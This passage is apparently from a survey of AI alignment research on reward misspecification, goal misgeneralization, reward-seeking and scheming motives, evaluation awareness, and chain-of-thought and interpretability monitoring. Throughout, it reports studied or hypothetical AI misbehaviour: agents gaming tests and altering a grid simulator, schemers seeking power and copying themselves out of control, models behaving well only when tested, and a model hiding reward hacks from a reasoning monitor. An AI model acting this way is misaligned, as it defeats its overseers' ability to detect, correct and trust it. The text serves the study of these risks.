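A designer can also keep adjusting the reward during training. Gupta and colleagues wrote a program that adjusts the weight of a designer's advice according to how well the trained agent does on the original task. They tested it on balancing a pole, where the highest score is 500. An agent that simply added the advice to its reward scored 499 with good advice and 9 with bad advice. With their program, the agent scored 487 with good advice and 476 with bad advice. The program needs an accurate measure of the user's utility to compare the results with.

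### How more search can reverse a correlation

A proxy usually agrees with the user's utility on most of the plans an agent might consider. Suppose that for 999 of 1,000 possible plans, the proxy equals the user's utility, with values spread evenly between 0 and 10. The last plan is a loophole, with a proxy value of 20 and a utility of −50. The correlation between proxy and utility across all 1,000 plans is 0.76. The agent examines some plans at random and carries out the one with the highest proxy value.

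| Plans examined | Average proxy value | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 20 | −50 |

At first, a more thorough search helps the user because the agent finds better ordinary plans. Beyond that point, searching further yields only slightly better ordinary plans, while the agent's chance of finding the loophole keeps growing. A designer who tested the proxy only on agents that examined up to ten plans would conclude that more search is better.

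Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made an early systematic study of this effect. They trained agents on nine proxy rewards across four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the video game *Riverraid*. They measured the results with a separate "true reward", which served as the user's utility, and varied the agents' capability in four ways.

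| What increased | Where | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the neural networks | All four environments | Usually rose | Fell for five of the nine proxies |
| Training time | *Riverraid* | Rose | Rose, then fell |
| Precision of actions | Traffic | Stayed about the same | Fell |
| Quality of observations | COVID | Stayed about the same | Fell slightly |

For four of the five proxies that did harm as the networks grew, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size. In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway. The true goal was to shorten the average commute, and the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks merged, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp, which can raise the average speed. For example, if ten cars are driving at 20 meters per second and an eleventh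 merges, all eleven might slow to 18. If the eleventh stays on the ramp, the average is slightly higher, at 200/11 or about 18.2, but that car never arrives.

In the COVID task, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals filled up. This kept both illness and the average level of restrictions low, but the public would have seen little reason for the measures.

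With the other four proxies, larger networks did no harm. One of these, the *Riverraid* proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, did do harm after longer training. In another version of *Riverraid*, the proxy rewarded a pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. Overall, larger networks did harm with one of the four proxies that included the right goals but weighted them wrongly, and with four of the five that measured the wrong thing or only part of the system. Nine hand-made proxies are too few to establish a general rule. But the study shows that improvement on a proxy can harm the user long before an agent is perfect, and that the trend among weaker agents may not reveal the harm in advance.

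### Newer results from language models

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys similar findings for language models. In the best-known one, from a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues, the learned reward keeps rising as the model trains against it, while the quality of the answers rises and then falls. Later work found the same decline with direct preference optimization, which trains no separate reward model, sometimes before the model had finished its first pass through the training data.

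The decline can happen without training the language model. A developer can have a model write many answers and keep the one with the highest learned reward, much as the agent above chose among 1,000 plans. According to the survey, Khalaf and colleagues showed that for a broad class of such methods, quality must first rise and then fall.

A better judge doesn't always solve the problem. Another study found that reward models that reason before scoring were better at judging a fixed set of answers than ones that score immediately. When developers trained language models against the reward models, this advantage shrank and often reversed. Larger language models can also be better at pleasing a judge. Pandey and colleagues tested twelve models and found that the larger ones flattered users more. The survey attributes this to larger models being better at working out what users already believe.

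Wang and colleagues call the eventual decline a "structural guarantee" of training against a simplified reward. That doesn't hold for every proxy, because some imperfect proxies have the same best policy as the user's utility. In the earlier example with three actions, an agent that fully maximizes rewards of 3, 1 and 2 always takes A, as the user wants. These studies measure different things, such as training time, the number of answers to choose from and model size, so their results don't combine into a single curve of harm against capability.

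### How much the designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent at the far end of such a curve, one that knows exactly how its environment works and always finds the best policy for its reward. The reward is "consequentialist", meaning that it depends only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it. The designer fixes it before the agent learns about the environment. Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about the user's utility such a reward must contain to be safe.

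They compare the agent with two baselines that use no information about what the user wants:

- An *uninformed policy* also uses no information about the environment. A robot controlled by a random neural network, for instance, falls over and lies there. The best expected utility of any such policy, V₀, is the value of roughly leaving the world as it is.
- An *uninformed reward* is an arbitrary goal, which the capable agent pursues with full knowledge of the environment. The robot might rearrange the world to produce whatever camera images a random network scores highly. V̄ is the expected utility from the best such reward, and σ is the standard deviation of that utility.

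Utility ranges from −1 to 1. Marklund and colleagues focus on cases where V̄ is close to 0 and V₀ is much higher. They choose a safety threshold V† between V̄ + σ/2 and V₀, and call any expected utility below it catastrophic. A catastrophe in this sense is worse than having no useful agent, but it isn't necessarily the worst possible outcome.

The theorem also uses the "attainability" of an outcome. This is the highest probability with which the agent could bring the outcome about, averaged over the environments it might face. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If the agent avoids catastrophe, its reward must contain at least

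(1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ/2)

bits of information about the user's utility, where

D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The proof assumes that the utilities of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that they are statistically independent of which outcomes the agent can reach.

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a simple case that doesn't need the σ term. Outcomes are either safe (utility 1) or unsafe (utility 0). One outcome in a thousand is safe, but an uninformed policy leads to a safe one 90 percent of the time. The threshold is 0.8. The outcomes fall into a million groups, and the agent will be able to reach only those in one group. Nobody knows which one when the designer writes the reward.

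The agent chooses the highest-reward outcome in the group it can reach. For the agent to be safe 80 percent of the time, its reward must rank a safe outcome first in about 80 percent of the groups. This requires an average of D(0.8 ‖ 0.001), or about 7.25 bits of information per group, so a million groups require 7.25 million bits. With less information, the capable agent is safe less than 80 percent of the time, even though random behavior would have been safe 90 percent of the time.

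That is less than a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. The theorem is alarming only if p is much smaller or safe outcomes are much rarer. Marklund and colleagues suggest that identifying one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These are rough guesses. By the formula, identifying one takes terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost as rare as any particular record of everything the agent will observe.

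Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so the software still passes. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible failures to forbid them all in advance.

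### Can the agent generalize?

The assumption of independent utilities means that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But a real agent can generalize, for example by inferring from one bad blackout that another would also be bad. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version of the theorem, in which outcomes fall into known categories and all outcomes in a category have the same utility. The formula stays the same, but p is now the highest probability with which the agent can reach *some* outcome in a category.

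They argue that this makes little difference, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. In the extreme case, either all the outcomes in a category are attainable or none are, and p stays the same. But much depends on this assumption. Suppose a category contains a million outcomes, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, independently of the others. There is then a 63 percent chance that the agent can reach at least one of them. If the other numbers stay as before, the requirement falls from 7.25 million bits to about 11.5. The theorem gives only a minimum, so 11.5 bits might not be enough, but it no longer shows that a safe reward is impractical.

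A user needs to know whether the agent can almost always reach some broad categories of safe outcomes, such as "the grid keeps running as it does now", and whether a reward can describe them without loopholes.

### Limited capability can be safe and useful

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a reward with very little information can still help if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. Their limited agent starts from P₀, a random choice among the best uninformed policies, and chooses each policy π with probability proportional to

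P₀(π) · exp(λ · expected reward of π).

The formula for a language model with a penalty for moving away from a reference model has the same form. The number λ measures how hard the agent pursues the reward. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the reward, and as λ grows it comes closer to maximizing the reward exactly.

The theorem applies when some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. In these cases, for any positive number of bits, however small, there is a reward containing at most that many bits and a λ above 0 that together give the user more than V₀. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law".

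When λ is small, raising it changes the user's expected utility in proportion to the covariance between the reward and the user's utility, so any positive correlation helps at first. In the example with 1,000 plans, a random choice gives the user an average utility of 4.9. The average is 5.7 with λ = 0.15 and 3.8 with λ = 0.3. With λ = 1 it is −49.7, because the agent almost always chooses the loophole.

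Developers already limit their models in similar ways, by penalizing departures from an earlier model or by stopping training early. But the theorem shows only that a suitable λ exists, not how to find it or how much the user gains. The best λ depends on the user's utility, which the designer can't fully measure. A stricter limit also reduces what a capable agent can achieve.

### Does the theorem apply to real agents?

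Real agents don't maximize their rewards exactly. Developers usually stop training early and then release a model that no longer learns. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model isn't explicitly maximizing an outcome-based reward when people use it. It might still behave as if it were, and they leave for future work the conditions under which it would be safe.

More capable agents may come closer to maximizing their reward exactly, but the theorem doesn't show how close an agent must come before catastrophe follows. Pan and colleagues' agents were far from perfect and still did harm, so a proxy can fail without exact maximization. But a car stuck on a ramp is a much smaller failure than the catastrophes Marklund and colleagues have in mind.

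The assumption of a fixed reward may be easier to avoid. In the example with a million groups, most of the 7.25 million bits cover situations that never arise. If the agent first finds out which group it can reach and then asks the user about that group's outcomes, the minimum falls to 7.25 bits. Marklund and colleagues recommend this kind of continuing feedback, in which the agent asks about outcomes it is unsure of and the designer corrects it as it acts.

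For this to work, users must be able to recognize a bad plan before the agent carries it out, since some mistakes are irreversible. The agent's reward must also give it no reason to manipulate the answers. Wang and colleagues describe language models that tailor their answers to a judge's weaknesses, and warn that a model and its judge can come to share blind spots. They also cite experiments by Wolf and colleagues, who repeatedly retrained a reward model with new human feedback. This slowed the decline in quality, but each round helped less than the one before.

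Another option is to reward actions instead of outcomes, for example by training the agent to imitate people. The theorem doesn't cover such rewards. But the designer then needs to know which actions are good, and one reason to build a very capable agent is to have it do things nobody yet knows how to do, such as cure cancer.

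## Trained AI models that behave alike for different reasons

An agent that maximizes a written reward function has a definite goal, even if nobody can identify it from the agent's behavior. A neural network trained with a reward may contain no such function. Suppose a designer trains a network in the three-state environment, using the user's utility as the reward, and it learns to take the detour. It may have learned to compare the returns of the two routes, or just to head for s1. Either way, the user gets 1.08. If the step from s1 to s2 later becomes worthless, a network that compares returns can change its route, while one that just heads for s1 will keep going there.

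The training reward is the number that a training program uses to adjust a network. The trained network may act to maximize that number or something else, or it may not act to maximize anything.

### What the reward does during training

Consider an agent that learns by policy gradients. In the simplest version, after each attempt the program changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = η · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

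for each action a that the agent took in a state s. G is the return, η sets the size of the change, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes the action more likely. G appears only in the program that adjusts the network. The network's input is the state, and it can score well without representing the reward at all.

Mallen (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, borrows an example from the AI researcher Alex Turner. A robot's network contains a circuit that makes it grab trash whenever trash is near the middle of its view. If grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens the circuit, even though nothing in the circuit refers to reward. On this view, reward "chisels" habits and aims into the network, each active in certain circumstances.

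Some agents do pursue the training reward, because their designers built them to. A Q-learning agent picks the action with the highest estimated return, so its goal is the training reward, apart from errors in the estimates. A program that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward is similar.

Other networks could learn to pursue reward, but only if they can work out what earns it. A small network in a maze has no concept of a training program. A language model may have read a great deal about how developers train language models, and it can often guess how they will score a task. Mallen argues that varied training then favors a general motive. On a new kind of task, the model's existing habits may not help, but considering what would score well still does. When that reasoning produces a successful answer, training strengthens it. Mallen compares this with how language models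 learn general patterns of text instead of memorizing each passage.

The argument depends on the tasks being varied. If a developer uses only a handful of scoring methods, a model with a separate motive for each may perform as well as one with a general interest in reward, and training then does little to favor the latter.

### Two goals that agree on the training levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In training, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. The mouse earns reward only for reaching the cheese, but it may learn to go to the corner instead. If the cheese is later somewhere else, a mouse that learned this still runs skillfully to the corner.

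This is called goal misgeneralization. In a new situation, an agent keeps its abilities but acts as if it had a goal its designer didn't intend. A mouse that simply got lost would also have failed to generalize, but that wouldn't be goal misgeneralization, because the mouse wouldn't be competently pursuing the wrong goal. Two groups of researchers introduced the term and gave examples in 2022.

Goal misgeneralization can happen even if the training reward equals the user's utility. Pan and colleagues' traffic agent had a faulty reward, which favored high average speed over short commutes. The mouse's reward is correct on every level, and the problem is the choice of training levels.

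Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this precise. A level is one version of the environment, such as one layout of the maze. They compare a true goal with a proxy goal on each level:

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best return under the true goal by more than C.

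The first condition is that every policy optimal for the proxy on a level is also optimal for the user's utility there. This is the condition that guarantees the user zero regret, applied to one level at a time. Training on such a level can never push the agent away from optimally pursuing the proxy. The danger comes when the share α of distinguishing levels in training is close to 0 and the share β among later levels is larger.

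The effect appears in a toy model of learning in which the mouse goes either to the corner or elsewhere. The mouse is drawn to the corner with strength c and to the cheese with strength k. The odds that it goes to the corner are e^(c+k) to 1 if the cheese is there and e^(c−k) to 1 if the cheese is elsewhere.

Training on levels with the cheese in the corner raises c and k by equal amounts, so c − k doesn't change. If the mouse starts with c = 1 and k = 0 and trains until c = 3 and k = 2, it finds the cheese on 99.3 percent of these levels. When the cheese is elsewhere, it still goes to the corner 73 percent of the time, the same as before training.

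Adding a few training levels with the cheese away from the corner hardly helps. If one level in a thousand is like this, and training follows the average gradient until the mouse again reaches 99.3 percent on the ordinary levels, the chance of wrongly going to the corner falls only from 73.1 to 72.5 percent. If half the levels are like this, the chance falls to 0.7 percent.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more general version. They scale returns to between 0 and 1 and assume training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is at most ε, training might find a policy that is optimal for the proxy and loses more than βC of the true return after the shift.

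The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy on every level. This policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. With α = 0.001, ε = 0.01, C = 0.5 and β = 1, it loses at most 0.001 on average in training and more than 0.5 afterwards. The theorem shows only that training could produce such a policy. Which policy training produces depends on where the network starts and which patterns it learns easily, just as the outcome in the toy model depends on the starting values of c and k.

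### Searching for the levels where the goals differ

Domain randomization, the standard way to train for many situations, draws levels from a fixed distribution and maximizes the average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimizing the worst-case regret instead. In regret-based unsupervised environment design, a second program searches for levels that maximize the agent's regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, this program can keep choosing levels with the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow it.

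In the idealized case, the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on every available level and the best possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore on average under any distribution of those levels. The designer doesn't need to know what the proxy is or which levels are distinguishing.

The adversary has to look for high regret, not just low return. If one maze has its cheese behind solid walls, no policy can earn anything there. Every policy then has a worst-case return of 0, even one that always goes to the corner, so maximizing worst-case return gives no reason to prefer a better policy. Regret in that maze is also 0, so an adversary that maximizes regret picks a maze where the mouse could have done better.

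Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in randomly generated grid environments. Domain randomization produced goal misgeneralization when distinguishing levels were rare. The regret-based methods were more robust, and the more advanced ones failed less often, but they didn't find a minimax-regret policy in every case. The theory assumes an adversary that always finds the highest regret. With a weaker adversary, the bound on the loss grows in proportion to how far short of the highest regret it falls. Real training also has to estimate regret, because the best possible return on a new level is usually unknown.

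The guarantee also covers only levels that the designer can generate, and it requires the training reward to be correct on the rare levels. A designer can easily move cheese, but it is much harder to create a convincing training level in which a language model could take over its developer's computers. A model that recognizes the level as artificial may not behave as it would in a real case. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, the method can't help. For such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention another approach, in which the agent asks an expert what to do, at some cost, when it detects that a situation is unfamiliar.

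Low regret on every level still doesn't identify the agent's goal. If cheese is the only thing that smells, a mouse that seeks the strongest smell does as well as one that seeks cheese. The difference matters to the user only if the mouse might face a maze that the training program couldn't build, where something else smells stronger than the cheese.

### Which motives survive training

Developers can rarely list the goals that training might have given a language model, but Mallen's behavioral selection model is a way to reason about them. Mallen defines a motive for X as a pattern that favors actions it predicts will lead to X. This definition describes how the model's choices depend on its situation, and doesn't assume that any part of the network looks like a desire. Two models can therefore make all the same choices in training and still have different motives, as long as they would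 choose differently in some other situation.

The model predicts motives from how strongly training selects for the behavior they produce and how likely they were in the first place. For selection, Mallen draws a causal graph of a coding model that earns reward for passing tests and for a high score from a reward model. The main path is roughly:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term consequences

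"Influence in deployment" means that the motive still affects the model's behavior once people use the model. To judge how well a motive would survive, an observer finds its aim on the graph and asks whether a model good at achieving that aim would also preserve the motive.

A reward-seeker aims at reward. Mallen counts it among the *fitness-seekers*, which aim at influence in deployment or at one of its close causes. A *schemer* aims at a consequence of influence, such as producing as many paperclips as possible in the long run, and behaves well in training to gain the influence it needs. A mixture of narrower motives, which Mallen calls a "kludge", aims at things that lead to reward, such as passing tests when a task has tests and pleasing the reward model when it doesn't. With the right weights on its motives, such a mixture earns as much reward as a reward-seeker.

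All of these motives can be optimal in training. Others earn high reward only if the agent lacks certain abilities. Suppose a model wants a high reward to appear in the log files, which record the reward but don't affect it. If it can achieve this only by passing the tests, training strengthens the motive. If it learns to edit the files, it can get what it wants without raising the reward used in training, so the motive loses its advantage.

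A model with the motives its developers intend often gets slightly less than the maximum reward, because the training reward contains errors. For example, suppose each task has ten tests, and one task in a hundred includes a test that only wrong code can pass. A model that always writes correct code passes 9.99 tests per task on average, while a reward-seeker passes 10.

That small difference matters more the longer training continues. Suppose the odds start at 9 to 1 in favor of the intended motive, and each task multiplies the reward-seeker's side by e^0.001. After 1,000 tasks, the intended motive still has a 77 percent chance of prevailing. After 5,000 tasks, that chance falls to 6 percent. Mallen similarly compares training to Bayesian inference, in which a strong prior can outweigh weak evidence. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the shortcuts that would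 have earned reward, so training never reinforces those shortcuts and the models stay closer to what they learned from human text.

Developers can also reduce the difference by correcting the tests or changing the instructions. If the prompt tells the model to pass every test, even when the test is wrong, then passing the faulty one counts as following instructions, and training no longer works against the motive to follow them. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. Even without these changes, the model may keep the intended motive and add a narrow habit of passing faulty tests, which together earn the full 10.

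Mallen lists several reasons why some optimal motives may be more likely than others, and the reasons favor different motives. One favors schemers, since a huge variety of long-term goals would lead to the same behavior in training. Reward-seekers are faster because they don't have to work out why reward serves some further goal, and narrow habits are faster still. A schemer that never has occasion to do anything except earn reward may also lose the rest of its motive through disuse and become a reward-seeker. Mallen doesn't quantify these considerations, so the model identifies candidate motives but doesn't predict how likely each one is.

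Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework called trait selection decomposition, which quantifies how different training pressures make a trait more or less common. Its developers checked it on several models and training setups. Measurements made with it could test arguments like Mallen's for traits that an experimenter can observe, but this excludes a motive that has no effect during training.

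### What each motive does when incentives change

Developers can sometimes tell these motives apart by changing what the model stands to gain. In an "honest test", they credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. The next table extends Mallen's account to three situations. An influence-seeker is a fitness-seeker that seeks its own influence rather than reward.

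| Motive | Honest test | Ordinary use, with scoring | A chance to gain lasting power unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Takes the reward | Does what scores well | Takes it if that brings more reward |
| Influence-seeker | Refuses, to avoid retraining | Does what keeps it in use | Takes it if that protects its influence |
| Schemer | Refuses, to avoid retraining | Behaves well while that serves its goal | Takes it |
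| Narrow motives | Depends on which motives the offer triggers | Mostly acts as in training | Depends on the motives |
| Intended motive | Refuses | Does what the user wants | Declines |

A model that accepts the offer probably has some interest in reward. If a model refuses, developers can't conclude that it has the motive they intended, because a schemer that understands the test would also refuse.

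Schemers can have completely different long-term goals, but power helps with nearly all of them, so Mallen considers it fairly predictable that they will try to gain power in deployment. This could include copying themselves out of their developer's control or deliberately doing poor work on safety research. A schemer that can't tell a trap from a real opportunity may reveal itself and lose its influence.

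The label can also apply to only part of a model's behavior. According to Mallen, the language model Claude 3 Opus rarely schemed, but when it did, it was to protect animal welfare in some situations and long-term harmlessness in others. Mallen also mentions a model studied by Anthropic researchers that pursued reward hacks when coding but behaved well in conversations. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed the reward hacking.

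### How much the selection model can predict

Some unintended motives may be less dangerous than others, because fitness-seekers may go on behaving well. If developers keep scoring the model's work after release, or plausibly could, a reward-seeker still has a reason to do what scores well. Mallen considers such models "more controllable" in this sense, but warns that they could still generalize strangely or overpower people. Their good behavior also depends on who controls the score, since someone else who can credibly offer a higher reward can redirect a reward-seeker, as the developers do in an honest test.

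The basic graph also leaves out much of what developers do between training a model and releasing it. They test it on tasks that weren't part of training, study it in other ways, and retrain it if they dislike what they find. This selects against a strict reward-seeker, which is no longer optimal because it fails honest tests and developers try to remove its motive. It may favor an influence-seeker or a schemer that recognizes the test and passes it, or a model with the intended motive, which passes without needing to recognize the test.

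Another objection is that a model's motives may change after training. A model that reasons at length or keeps notes between tasks can notice that some of its motives conflict and try to reconcile them. A mixture of narrow motives might turn into a single broad goal that no training episode rewarded. Reflection could also bring the model closer to what its developers wanted, if the model concludes that its habit of passing faulty tests conflicts with its respect for users. The selection model is little help in predicting which is more likely, because selection acts on behavior in training and the reflection may come later.

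### When the agent can recognize a test

The identifiability theorems assume that the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, drops this assumption. In that paper, a hypothesis θ about the model's alignment determines a policy

π_θ(a | h, z),

where h is the interaction so far and z is any information available to the model that is correlated with being in a test. The model is "evaluation-aware" if its behavior depends on z. It doesn't have to know that it is in a test, and z may be nothing more than a typical style of test question.

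Two hypotheses are behaviorally equivalent for a set of tests if they assign the same probability to every possible result. Suppose model A always follows the rules, and model B follows them whenever a signal z indicates a test. If z is always right, A and B produce identical results on every test, but B may break the rules in use. Santos-Grueiro calls this *normative indistinguishability* and proves that, if policies can depend on z in this way, a finite set of behavioral tests can't show which of the equivalent hypotheses is true. Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because B passes those too.

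B may behave differently without planning to. A model may do well on tests only because they resemble its training data, and do badly elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes this fragility from strategic behavior, but the two look the same on the tests.

To show that a real language model can behave like B, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small one, Llama-3.2-3B, to follow different policies in different contexts. The model complied perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation, but its behavior diverged when the prompt conveyed the same purpose without those signs. The experiment shows that someone can deliberately produce such a model with ordinary supervised training, but it isn't evidence about how often normal training produces one.

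Despite this result, behavioral tests can still find specific failures, measure how well a model resists known attacks, and put an upper bound on how often it misbehaves under the tested conditions. They can also expose a model that recognizes tests imperfectly. Santos-Grueiro's definition counts any correlation between z and the test as evaluation awareness, but a weak correlation isn't enough for B to hide. If B misbehaves whenever it fails to recognize a test, and it recognizes 99 percent of them, it has a 37 percent chance of passing 100 tests and a 0.004 percent chance of passing 1,000.

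B can avoid detection by behaving well whenever it might be in a test, but then it also behaves well in every real situation that a tester could imitate. Realistic tests therefore limit what B can do even if they never catch it. The hard cases are situations that no tester can imitate convincingly, such as when a model actually controls the systems that could shut it down.

### What evaluators conclude about present models

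In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the AI company Anthropic assesses whether its own models might cause a catastrophe. It claims that the models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm covertly. It also claims that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across all situations without Anthropic knowing, based on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones, the details of the training process and an assessment of the finished models. Other claims concern safeguards such as monitoring. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

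METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed these arguments more than once. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", although it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR was more confident because people had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This is also behavioral evidence, but it comes from real use, where a policy like B's could have become apparent.

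The August report covered stronger models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) again agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

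If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, the user is safe from that plan whatever the model's motive. This argument will not cover a more capable model with the same motive. Evidence that the motive was good would apply better to the more capable model, but it is harder to get. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but as Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

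### Written reasoning as evidence

Most current language models write out a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If two models give the same answer, but one wrote that it would solve the problem properly and the other wrote that it would copy the expected output from the test file, a monitor can tell them apart without waiting for a situation where their answers differ.

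The evidence gets weaker if training puts pressure on the reasoning itself. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the company describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the penalty for reward hacking accidentally took the model's reasoning into account. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

| Measure | Change during training |
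|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning it in the other run.

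A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement. If the number of hacks rose by 26 percent, as the features associated with them did, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start, the model would have made 1,260 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 112 to 459, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 888 to 801. The model could avoid the penalty either by not hacking or by hacking without mentioning it, so for this purpose the penalized tasks were non-distinguishing levels. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

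Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) examines two abilities of OpenAI's models that could make their reasoning less informative. One is solving problems without writing any reasoning, which improves with better text prediction and some architecture changes. The other is controlling what the reasoning looks like, which can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models. Both are imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but together they suggest that monitoring will get harder as models improve. Developers may also notice these changes late. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark for this ability didn't exist yet.

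Bakker and Anwar (2026) report in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that models can become easier to monitor after a final stage of training that rewards them when their reasoning carries information about their own answers. The method uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn what a monitor looks for. It worked on all three models they tried whose reasoning had become less informative, in one case through training against a monitor. It also helped with models whose reasoning hadn't been degraded. However, reasoning that predicts a model's answer well doesn't necessarily explain what the model would do in a new situation.

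### Looking inside the network

Santos-Grueiro concludes that evaluators need evidence beyond a model's inputs and outputs. Interpretability research looks for it in the network's internal activity. In the maze, a researcher could look for an internal signal that tracks the cheese's position, change that signal without changing the maze, and see whether the mouse heads somewhere else. If it does, the cheese affects its choices. If it still goes to the corner, and changing an internal signal for the corner redirects it, the mouse has probably learned the proxy. The researcher can do this on ordinary levels, where both goals lead to the same path.

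Examining a model's internals could reveal how it plans, which is part of what Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be determined from behavior alone. A trained network has no readable planning code, so researchers would have to reconstruct how it turns predictions into choices. Finding a representation of reward inside a language model wouldn't be enough, because a model can represent how its developers score it without having a high score as its goal. Researchers would also have to show that changing the representation changes the model's behavior, and identify the situations in which it does.

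Evidence from inside a model is also incomplete. Researchers can examine a network only on the inputs they give it, and a circuit that responds to a real chance of gaining power may stay inactive on all of them. If a model has a mixture of narrow motives, finding one doesn't rule out others. However, a model that recognizes tests must process the signs of a test somewhere, so researchers can look for that processing and, if they find it, suppress it before testing the model again.

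How developers use an internal check also affects how much they can learn from it. Suppose one in five trained models has a dangerous motive, and a check flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and none of the others. If developers discard every flagged model, about 2.4 percent of the remaining models are dangerous. If they instead keep training each flagged model until it passes, and the training changes only the signal that the check measures, all the models pass but 20 percent are still dangerous.
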